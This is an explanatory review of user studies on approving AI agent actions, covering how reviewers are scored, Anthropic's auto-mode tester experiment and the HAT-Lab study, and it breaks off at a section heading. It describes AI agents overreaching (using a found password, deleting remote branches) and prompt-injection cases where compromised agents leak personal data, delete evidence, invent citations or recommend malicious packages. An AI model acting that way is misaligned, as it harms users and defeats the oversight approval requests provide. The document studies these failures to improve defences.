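# User studies of approving or rejecting actions proposed by AI agents

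## What an approval request asks of a person, and how studies score the answer

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Many agents ask their user for approval before taking an action with outside effects. Since 2024, researchers in computer security and human–computer interaction have run experiments to measure how often people approve actions that an attacker planted or that nobody requested, and whether a more detailed message, a warning or asking at a different time helps. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 included user approval during a task.

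### From tool call to approval request

An agent acts through tools. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services, each tool has a unique name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. In a tool call, the agent picks one tool and fills in its inputs, called arguments. For a tool that sends email, the arguments are the recipient, the subject, the text and any attachments.

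Suppose a user tells an agent to answer the email that arrived overnight. The agent calls one tool to list the new messages and another to open them, then drafts replies. Nothing has left the mailbox yet. The next call would send a reply to the user's landlord, and the application holds that call and shows an approval request: "Send email to Jo Marsh?" The person who answers is the reviewer. "Allow once" lets this call run, and "deny" cancels it. "Always allow" lets it run and stores an allow rule, which lets later calls of the same class run without a request.

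In Bedrock, Amazon's service for building agents, developers can mark the functions that need a user's consent, according to the AWS documentation page *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. When the agent selects a marked function, the service returns the function's details and a question for the user. The function runs only if the user chooses "confirm", and the agent receives the answer either way. Amazon recommends the feature as a protection against attacks on the agent.

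Unlike the other answers, "Always allow" approves calls that the reviewer has not seen. A user who picks it for the landlord's reply may have agreed to every later email, whatever its recipient or attachment. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks only widen what an agent is allowed to do, and they found only two products with any way to narrow it again.

### How a proposal goes wrong

The best-known danger is prompt injection. A language model takes in its user's request and the material it reads as one run of text, so a third party who can write into that material can plant instructions there. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing, with the AI system as the victim. In one of its examples, which matches the overnight email, an attacker has sent one of the messages, and an agent that is writing replies looks up the user's bank statements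 and shares them. A tool call that an agent proposes because of planted instructions is an injected action.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes two such cases. In overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior, the agent works toward the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far its action extends, for example by deleting a shared resource it took for a test copy. An email agent asked to answer the landlord overreaches if it also clears out a year of newsletters, and makes an honest mistake if it sends the reply to another contact who shares the landlord's name.

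The two can overlap. Anthropic describes an incident of its own in which an agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a code base) from a remote server, and attributes it to both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness. The company also names a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, but it had not seen this in practice when it wrote the post.

The cause of a wrong action determines where a reviewer can find evidence of the problem. If the action was injected, the evidence is in what the agent read during the task. If the agent overreached, it is in the user's request. If the agent made an honest mistake, it is often in facts the user knows but never typed in, such as which Marsh is the landlord.

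The cause also affects what counts as a wrong answer. Hardly anyone who understood the request would send bank statements to a stranger. But a user may be glad to have the newsletters deleted, and clicking "allow" arguably authorizes the deletion at that moment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counts such approvals as failures of protection because the action lay outside the assigned task, arguing that "user preference is not task authorization". Someone who thinks users may extend a task when they answer a request will judge the same approvals less harshly. This dispute mostly doesn't arise in experiments with injected actions.

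### What the reviewer has to compare

To decide well, a reviewer needs to consider together what the user asked for and ruled out, exactly what is about to run, and which earlier steps led to it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) argue that a conventional request describes only part of what is about to run and leaves out the user's instructions and the earlier steps.

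In one example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. While working, the agent opens a note from a vendor, and instructions hidden in the note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already permitted the tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

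Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the proposal to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the call and its arguments. A reviewer can therefore catch a local violation from a request that shows every argument in full, but not a cumulative one, however slowly they read.

It can be hard to tell from a request even what is about to run. For example, "Send email to Jo Marsh?" leaves out the email's text and attachment. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that applications show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks, but applications can ignore this. The tool's developer writes its name and description, and Yan notes that no central authority checks that these fully describe the tool's effects.

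The user's request can be just as unclear. Wang and colleagues cite "fix this bug" as an instruction too vague to settle borderline cases. They also discuss "read the file and follow its instructions", which gives the user's authority to whoever wrote the file. A reviewer who gave an instruction like that has no firm restriction to check the proposed action against, even if they remember the instruction perfectly.

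### Scoring the answers

Experimenters mix proposals they know are harmful or unauthorized with proper ones and record which ones reviewers approve. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized proposals that reviewers approve. The catch rate is the share of those same proposals that they reject, so the two rates add up to 100%. The legitimate approval rate is the share of proper proposals that reviewers approve.

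A low unsafe approval rate proves little by itself, since a reviewer who denies everything scores zero. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the legitimate approval rate, which is inadequate alone because someone who clicks "allow" every time without reading scores 100%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a parallel from memory research. If participants study 25 faces and are then tested on only those 25, a participant with total amnesia who always answers "yes, I saw this one" gets a perfect score. The test becomes informative only when the experimenter mixes in new faces.

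Anthropic uses the same two measures for software that decides in the user's place. The software's false-negative rate, the fraction of dangerous actions it lets through, is an unsafe approval rate. Its false-positive rate, the fraction of benign actions it blocks, is one minus the legitimate approval rate. People and software can therefore be compared on these measures, provided they judge the same proposals.

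If a new design raises the catch rate by ten points and lowers the legitimate approval rate by five, the two rates alone don't show whether reviewers are judging better or simply refusing more. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every request arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who refuses when that suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average than legitimate ones, but the two groups overlap because some harmful requests look innocent and some legitimate ones look odd. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

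Let H be the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses, which is the catch rate, and F the share of legitimate proposals that the reviewer refuses. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer refuses harmful and legitimate proposals equally often. A negative c means that the reviewer leans toward refusing, and a positive c means a lean toward approving. The sign depends on which answer the researcher treats as "yes", which here is refusal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who accept or reject an AI system's recommendations, treats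 acceptance as "yes", so a negative c there means a lean toward accepting.

Take two invented reviewers, Ruth and Omar, who each judge 100 harmful and 100 legitimate requests.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 50 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Omar | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | +0.22 |

For Ruth, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.84. For Omar, z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Both catch 80% of the bad requests, but Ruth does so by rejecting many good requests too, while Omar is better at telling them apart.

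Suppose that Ruth used to refuse 66% of harmful requests and 34% of legitimate ones, and that after a stern warning she refuses 80% and 50%. Her catch rate has risen by 14 points, which looks like a success on its own, but her d′ is still a little above 0.8. The warning made her more reluctant to approve requests but no better at telling which ones were harmful. To bring her closer to Omar, a designer would have to put something on the screen that makes harmful requests look different from legitimate ones.

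Overall accuracy does not solve the problem. In a worked example from the encyclopedia, one person answers 84% of items correctly and another 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2; the lower scorer says "yes" more readily. Conversely, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measures of accuracy and of agreement with an AI system can miss a shift in the threshold caused by the design itself. Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that a change in the inspectors' bias usually explains this, so remedies aimed at sharpening perception would usually fail. A drop in the catch rate over a long session with an agent could also come from a change in bias.

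Before signal detection theory was applied to approval requests, researchers had adapted it to people's responses to phishing, and *Many phish in the 𝒞* builds on that work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) identifies the overseer's ability to detect relevant cues as one precondition for successful monitoring. A bare request to send report.csv to the auditor contains no such cue, so reviewers would refuse it about as often when the file is harmful as when it is harmless. H would roughly equal F, and d′ would be near zero even for a conscientious reviewer. In an approval study, d′ therefore depends on both the reviewer and the information on the screen, and a low value does not by itself show that the reviewer did poorly.

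The measure is independent of the threshold only if suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that a plain yes-or-no task gives no way to test this. Harmful requests in these experiments are probably a mixture of obvious and invisible cases, which makes the assumption doubtful.

Having few trials also makes d′ hard to estimate. In Hossain and colleagues' study, each participant judged six malicious and six benign proposals. Anyone who refused all six malicious ones has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. A standard correction adds half a refusal to the count and one to the number of trials, which turns six out of six into 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93. Pooling all participants' answers can also avoid the problem, but Stanislaw and Todorov reserve it for people with similar sensitivity and bias. If a study reports results only for harmful proposals,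 F is missing and d′ can't be calculated.

### What a high approval rate can reveal

A company can count how often users of its deployed product approve requests, but it seldom knows which requests users should have rejected. Anthropic wrote that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of approval requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%. Anthropic says most of these requests are likely for safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

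The approval rate alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A careful reviewer who rejects 90% of the harmful requests, and 3% of the harmless ones because they are unnecessary or badly timed, approves 96.9% of all requests. A careless reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random, without reading any, approves 97.0%. The careful reviewer stops 30 times as many harmful actions, but the approval rates are almost the same because nearly all requests are harmless.

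Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual requests, so the same people do push back on some proposals. But users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as its approach or scope, so attentive users would also reject plans more often than single commands. Good evidence of inattention has to come from requests that an experimenter knows to be bad.

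The sensible threshold also depends on how rare harm is. The careful reviewer in the example leans toward approving, with a c of +0.30, but still refuses about 31 requests in every 1,000, at most one of which is harmful. *Beyond AI advice* similarly reports that leaning toward accepting recommendations improves performance when the AI system is more accurate than the person. A positive c therefore doesn't prove carelessness, and each product needs its own judgment of how many needless refusals one prevented accident is worth.

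### Choices in the design that move the numbers

Because real harm is rare, experimenters have to decide how much of it to plant. Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious. In Yan's simulation of an agent's workday, 7 of 18 actions were overreach. Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in each tester's session. The share matters because people miss a larger proportion of bad cases when bad cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this prevalence effect in tasks such as spotting rare abnormal blood cells, where people drift toward calling cells normal. It adds that pooling several people's answers may not cancel the error, since they all lean the same way. An experiment in which half the proposals are harmful will therefore tend to overstate the catch rate in everyday use. Comparing two approval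 screens within that experiment can still be sound if rarity affects both about equally.

Participants' expectations affect the results in the same way. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to approve or deny requests, in two practice trials and twelve real ones over about 20 minutes. Yan's participants began by judging sample actions that spent money, sent or published information, deleted something or opened private data, which must have drawn their attention to those consequences. Anthropic's testers were busy coding when the dangerous command appeared. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behavior was under test. That setting is closer to ordinary use, where the request interrupts work the reviewer cares about more.

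It also matters whose accounts and tasks are at stake. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and the dangerous command could never run because the company changed only the text on the screen. People with nothing to lose may approve actions more readily than they would on their own machine, but knowing that someone is watching may make them more cautious. Participants working on someone else's task also did not set the restriction they are supposed to enforce, and they lack the private knowledge, such as which Marsh is the landlord, that they would need to notice an honest mistake. The net direction of these effects is hard to guess.

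Finally, the agent can be a script or a working system. Yan's participants all saw the same 18 actions in every condition, so differences between groups cannot come from differences in the agent's behavior. A live agent may follow a planted instruction for one participant and ignore it for another, and a strong model may propose nothing harmful all session. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, used both approaches. It compared two interfaces on six set tasks, and people worked freely with a real agent only in three further tasks, where the agent ran under a restriction they had written.

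## Approving a dangerous command: the experiment with 1,053 testers

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the experimenters knew which request every participant should have refused. The experiment appeared in the article announcing that Claude Code would soon run by default in auto mode, where a second model rather than the user decides whether each action goes ahead. Anthropic wanted to know whether that model protects users at least as well as they protect themselves by answering approval requests.

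### Design and result

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, and the testers did not know which behavior was being tested.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. Allowing for sampling error, the underlying refusal rate is between about 12% and 16%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

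All the testers saw requests in the same existing design, so the experiment can't show whether clearer or more alarming requests would have worked better. The experiment also compares the testers with a model on the same commands, so readers can check whether both missed the same ones.

### Where the testers and the model disagreed

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused. Testers refused 143 commands in total, so both testers and auto mode stopped 137. That leaves 110 of the 1,053 commands that neither stopped.

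| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the model and the person to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. Adding the person would have prevented six more approvals, but it would have interrupted them for every request the model let through.

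The testers tended to miss the same commands as the model, which made them less useful as a second check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the model blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their refusals had been spread evenly across all the commands, they would have caught about 16 of the model's 116 misses instead of 6. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Some of the planted commands probably looked more innocent than others to both people and the model. Some may also have been less dangerous than the label suggests, but outsiders can't check because the article doesn't list them.

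It also doesn't give the number of different commands. If the vendor used only ten or so, the 89% would reflect about ten judgments that the model repeated many times, and a single command that it always let through could account for nearly all of its misses. This problem affects the testers' figure less, because that figure reflects the attention of 1,053 different people.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves. The table doesn't contradict that advice, because deliberately examining one important change is different from responding to an unannounced command among routine ones, as the testers did.

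### The fall over a session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't give group sizes, but if testers' catch rate never exceeded 17% at any point in the session, the overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 300 of the 1,053 testers were in the 5% group. The drop is still too large to be explained by a small sample. Even if that group had only 100 testers, about 5 would have blocked the command, compared with 17 expected at the early rate.

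The cause of the drop from 17% to 5% is less certain, because the testers were not randomly assigned to long and short sessions. Someone who approves everything at once reaches the fiftieth request quickly, while a careful reader may finish the session with twenty. The late group may therefore have contained more fast clickers from the start, in which case the drop would exaggerate how much any one person's attention declined. Placing the dangerous text at a randomly chosen request, in sessions of equal length, would settle the matter. One result in the paper partly addresses this doubt: auto mode blocked late commands as often as early ones, so the late ones were probably no harder to recognize.

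The decline, whatever its cause, explains little of the overall result. If all 1,053 testers had performed like the early group, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, a difference of 36 against 910 approvals. Even at the beginning, before they had much time to tire of the requests, five in six testers approved the command, though they may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their own work.

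### What may have pushed the testers' figure up or down

The article doesn't report how often the testers approved legitimate requests. This omission doesn't bias the 13.6% refusal rate for the dangerous command, but it makes the rate hard to interpret. Claude Code's real users reject 3% of approval requests. If the testers refused ordinary requests at that rate, their d′ was 0.78 and their c was +1.49, which is nearly the sensitivity of the invented reviewer Ruth with a far stronger lean toward approving. If they refused 13.6% of ordinary requests too, their d′ was zero and they weren't reading at all. The published figures are consistent with either case. Greater suspicion would help the testers catch many more dangerous commands in the first case, but would only make them refuse more of everything in the second.

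The model in auto mode refused far more of the planted commands than the testers did. But its refusal rate on the testers' ordinary commands is also missing, so we can't tell how much of that difference comes from the model being stricter about commands in general.

Swapping in a planted command probably made the task easier, because the command could be unrelated to the coding work the agent had been doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task, and 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully. If testers behave as these practitioners say they do, a mismatched command should have stood out, and an attacker's command that fitted the work would get through more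 than 86% of the time. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to spot too. A weaker argument for the opposite conclusion is that testers who noticed the mismatch may have taken it for a fault in the test software and clicked on.

A more serious problem is that the testers had nothing to lose, which would make them look worse than real users. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees said they pay less attention there because they rely on the isolation. A tester who approves a disk-wiping command in a disposable workspace may be making a reasonable decision for that workspace.

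Research on web security found such an effect long before coding agents existed. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) studied 67 customers of one bank as they did routine online banking while increasingly alarming signs suggested that the connection was insecure. Some used their own accounts, while others played the part of a doctor with a test account. The role players behaved significantly less securely, so a study in which participants risk nothing of their own can make people look more careless than they are. But customers using their own accounts also missed or ignored warning signs. When the researchers removed the personal image that helps customers recognize the bank's site, 23 of 25 of them typed in their passwords anyway.

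The testers' background could also matter. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the chart's caption, as reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If some of them seldom use a command line, they may have approved a command because they didn't understand it. Their catch rate would then be lower than that of experienced developers, though many users of coding agents aren't experienced developers either.

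Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product that contains auto mode. It chose the test's design and published the result to justify a change of default. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test built from clearly dangerous commands favors it. These factors would tend to widen the gap.

Some features of the study weaken this objection. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions. The blinding kept testers from hunting for the dangerous command, as they surely would have if they had known about it, and the presence of an evaluator should, if anything, have made them more careful. The best reply is the size of the gap between the testers and auto mode. For the testers to match auto mode's 89% catch rate, 794 of the 910 approvals would have to come from people who approved only because the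 setting was artificial and would have refused on their own machines. If half of the 910 did, the testers' true catch rate would be about 57%, four times the published 13.6% but still well below 89%. The finding that auto mode caught more than the testers is therefore much more reliable than the 13.6% figure, which could be considerably too low for people guarding their own work.

Willison, who had no part in the study, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the model still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

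### Independent evidence

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent is a browser game, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The player approves or denies a stream of commands from a coding agent, some routine and some harmful. Players lose points for approving threats or blocking safe commands, and each mistake freezes the game for a couple of seconds. A run lasts 60 seconds, according to *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, scalex.dev's post introducing the game. The published data cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

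On average, players caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate. The threats most like Anthropic's commands were those the game's author classes as obviously destructive, such as a command to delete everything on the machine. Players caught 88.3% of these, about the same share as auto mode caught in Anthropic's study.

The players had advantages over the testers. The game told them to expect threats, about 34% of the commands were threats, and they had no other work to do. They also chose to play, many of them probably after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The same person could play repeatedly. Time pressure worked against the players, but on balance these conditions must have raised their catch rate. Still, the result makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of the testers' approvals, at least if the testers knew the command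 line about as well as the players did. People who are looking for an obviously destructive command usually recognize it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment, who had a task to finish and saw one such command among dozens of harmless ones, were evidently not looking for it.

Unlike Anthropic's data, the game's data also include needless refusals. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears old build output, 45% of the time. Seven percent of players approved everything. An average catch rate hides these groups, and the testers' 13.6% may likewise combine a few people who read each request with many who read none.

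Players of the game did worse on less obvious threats. They missed 35.0% of commands that reached beyond the agent's proper scope, for example by opening a file of cloud passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze" (64.7%), which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The agent's history, just above the request, showed that this script would send data to an outside server. Anthropic used only clearly dangerous commands, so its testers' catch rate is probably a poor guide to how often people catch disguised ones, which give both people and models fewer clues.

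The game also provides some evidence of a decline over time. The author grouped runs by the number of commands completed, which partly separates fast players from slow ones. In every group, the miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again toward the end. But players may have been rushing to score as the clock ran out, and a rise within one minute is weak evidence about a working day.

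Evidence about developers working on their own projects comes from surveys. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The testers in the experiment had nothing to lose, whereas 65 of the survey respondents work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported more approval without close review than the other respondents for six of the seven types.

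High stakes do not reliably make developers careful, but these answers don't confirm a figure as low as 13.6%. Depending on the type of action, between 21% and 36% of respondents said they often approve without close review, so most say they usually look. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Either these developers review more carefully than Anthropic's testers, or they overestimate how careful they are.

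A laboratory study gives some reason to suspect overrating. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in many cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. The study concerns finished code, not commands awaiting approval, and its defects were subtler than a command meant to look dangerous. But Anthropic's testers also had no failed check to alert them, and the only sign of danger was the wording of the request.

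## Noticing that an agent has been hijacked, and what warnings add

A reviewer can refuse a proposed action without realizing that the agent is working for an attacker. When the invoice agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, one user may click "deny" only because the report isn't due until Friday. The agent still has the vendor's hidden instructions and may try another way. A second user may find the agent's behavior odd but approve anyway because nothing in this request looks wrong. The catch rate counts the first decision as a success and the second as a failure, even though only the second user suspected anything.

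Users also need to notice a hijacked agent when there is no action to approve or reject, because it can still do damage through a summary, ranking or price comparison that they believe and act on. In February 2026, researchers published an experiment that directly measured whether users noticed a hijacked agent, using a platform they had built called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory).

### Nine compromised agents

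The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Nearly all used AI agents at least occasionally, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant took on a role, such as a project manager choosing a job candidate, and worked through three of nine scenarios in about 40 minutes. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the tasks, and they didn't know that the researchers had compromised every agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attacks succeeded in 98.9% of trial runs, so almost everyone encountered them.

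| The agent's job | What the attack made it do | Where a user could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spell "University" as "Universität" | In the letter |
| Rank job candidates | Inflate one candidate's qualifications | By comparing the résumés |
| Write a medical report | Overstate a depression score | By adding up the questionnaire |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudge its quality | By reading the code |
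| Answer a question from the web | Switch off its search tool and invent citations | By looking up the citations |
| Recommend a software package | Name a malicious lookalike | In the package name |
| Book a doctor's visit, then a flight | Put health details in the flight booking | In the booking's "special requirements" |
| Compare ride prices | Add $10 to a competitor's fare | By checking the fare elsewhere |
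| Answer email | Send personal data to the attacker, then delete the evidence | Almost nowhere afterward |

Only the booking and email agents took an outside action that an approval request could have paused, and both acted without asking. In most of the other scenarios, the attack corrupted the agent's answer, so users who noticed could distrust it but had no tool call to refuse. The experiment therefore can't show how often users would refuse a hijacked agent's actions, and its figures aren't comparable with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

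### What participants noticed under three warnings

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start, much like a website's cookie notice. Another saw a small icon and warning beside each of the agent's responses. The third saw a dialog that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

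The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, and separately counted those who could also describe the attack. The noticing rate was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Far fewer participants described the attack correctly (2.7% with the disclaimer).

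The researchers write that they randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results list group sizes of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303. Each person completed three scenarios, and the percentages fit the totals from only one set, so the analysis must have used that set.

| Warning | Stated group | Group in the results | Scenarios completed | Scenarios where the participant noticed something |
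|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 101 | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) |
| Persistent reminder | 103 | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) |

The counts in the last column are reconstructions, but they add up to 128 of 909, or 14.1%, the overall rate the researchers report. The separate rates for technical professionals and everyone else fit the same totals. The stated group sizes don't fit the reported rates, because no whole number out of 103 people, or out of their 309 scenarios, rounds to 20.0%.

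The headline figure of 8.6% is therefore a share of scenarios, although the researchers present it as a share of participants. By their count, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one scenario. In the disclaimer group, the 47 cases could have come from 16 to 47 people, or 9% to 26% of the group. Most people still missed everything, but "8.6% of participants" understates how many noticed something.

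The group sizes alone don't show why a random split into three equal groups became 183, 60 and 60. The equal sizes may have been reported by mistake. The researchers may have recruited some of the disclaimer group separately, in which case the groups could differ in other ways. The most damaging possibility is that they moved 82 people into the disclaimer group because those people hadn't noticed the reminder or the alert. The study would then be comparing attentive people with inattentive ones, which would exaggerate the effect of the warnings.

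If the assignment was sound, both stronger warnings beat the disclaimer by more than chance would explain, even if each person's three answers count as only one. The five-point gap between the reminder and the alert would arise by chance about one time in four, so the researchers' ranking of the alert above the reminder is unproven.

### What the comparison leaves out

Every group saw a warning, so the disclaimer's effect can't be measured. It probably added little, since only 24% of the people who saw it said they had noticed it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,610 participants, did include an unlabeled group. The chatbot in that experiment flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and a basic notice that it was an AI made no significant difference to any measure of how people saw it. The 8.6% is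 therefore probably close to the rate at which people would notice attacks like these without a warning.

The experiment also had no scenarios with an uncompromised agent, so it is unknown how often participants would have called such an agent's work unusual. A reminder beside every response might make people more likely to answer "unsure" whatever the agent does. In signal detection terms, that would be a change of criterion with no gain in sensitivity.

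The descriptions partly address this worry, since a person who can explain the attack isn't just being jumpy. Participants apparently identified the attack in 17.2% of scenarios with the interrupting alert, against 2.7% with the disclaimer. (The researchers call both figures perception rates in one passage, but elsewhere give 2.7% as the rate of correct identification.) Among people who noticed something, that is about two in three with the alert and one in three with the disclaimer. However, because the alert described the problem, some of these participants may have been repeating what they had read in the dialog. Even though the alert interrupted people's work to warn them about suspicious output, they later reported nothing unusual in three out of four scenarios.

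The timing of the questions is unclear too. The researchers describe asking them after all three scenarios, but also list the answers among measures taken during the tasks. Their sample questionnaire explains the manipulation two questions after asking whether the participant noticed anything. If participants filled in a questionnaire after each scenario, they knew about the attacks by the second scenario, and the low rates would be even more surprising. If they answered everything at the end, some may have forgotten something odd they had noticed half an hour earlier.

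### Confidence, expertise and missed attacks

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants reported at least moderate trust in AI systems to do tasks correctly, and 75.9% said they often double-check the results. About three quarters were confident that they could spot a problem, but they noticed attacks in 8.0% of scenarios, about as often as less confident participants (8.9%).

The researchers drew six explanations from participants' comments. They stress tunneling most, in which people absorbed in a task have no attention left for anything else. One participant reported missing the risk alerts because of being "more focused on solving problems". Others checked the first few results and trusted the rest, tolerated risks because the agent was so useful, or assumed that a capable system must also be safe. Good experiences made some people less careful over time. Finally, the researchers suggest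 that a warning can itself reassure people.

The researchers go further and propose a sequence in which usefulness leads people to check less, checking less leads them to trust more, and trust leads to surrender. This is plausible, but it rests on remarks by different people after a single short session. Following the same users for weeks would test it properly.

Participants who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed attacks far more often than the rest (24.3% against 6.9%). The researchers take this as support for a "security mindset" of active questioning, but finding the output inconsistent is nearly the same as noticing something unusual, so the comparison is less informative than it seems. Participants' prior attitudes and experience are better evidence. The 85 who noticed something had started with lower trust in AI than the others (3.68 against 3.96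 on a five-point scale), and 81% of them had seen or heard of AI failures before, compared with 65% of the others.

Technical professionals noticed hijacking less often than other participants under every warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and attribute it to specialists judging the quality of an agent's output while trusting how it was produced.

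The evidence for this effect is weaker than its name suggests. Across the three warnings combined, a gap this size would arise by chance about one time in six. Professionals did worst on the malicious software package, where none of them noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of the others. Those percentages fit groups of 22 and 37 people, so the difference would be three people. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate did clearly worse than those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), but a higher degree isn't the same as expertise in the task.

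Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite pattern among programmers supervising a coding agent. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects planted in the agent's code, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough too, because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Both studies could be right, because skill helps people find bugs in code they are reading much more than it helps them spot a malicious package with a familiar-looking name. The safest conclusion is that people can't rely on technical skill or practice with agents to expose an attack.

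### Friction that helps, and warnings that reassure

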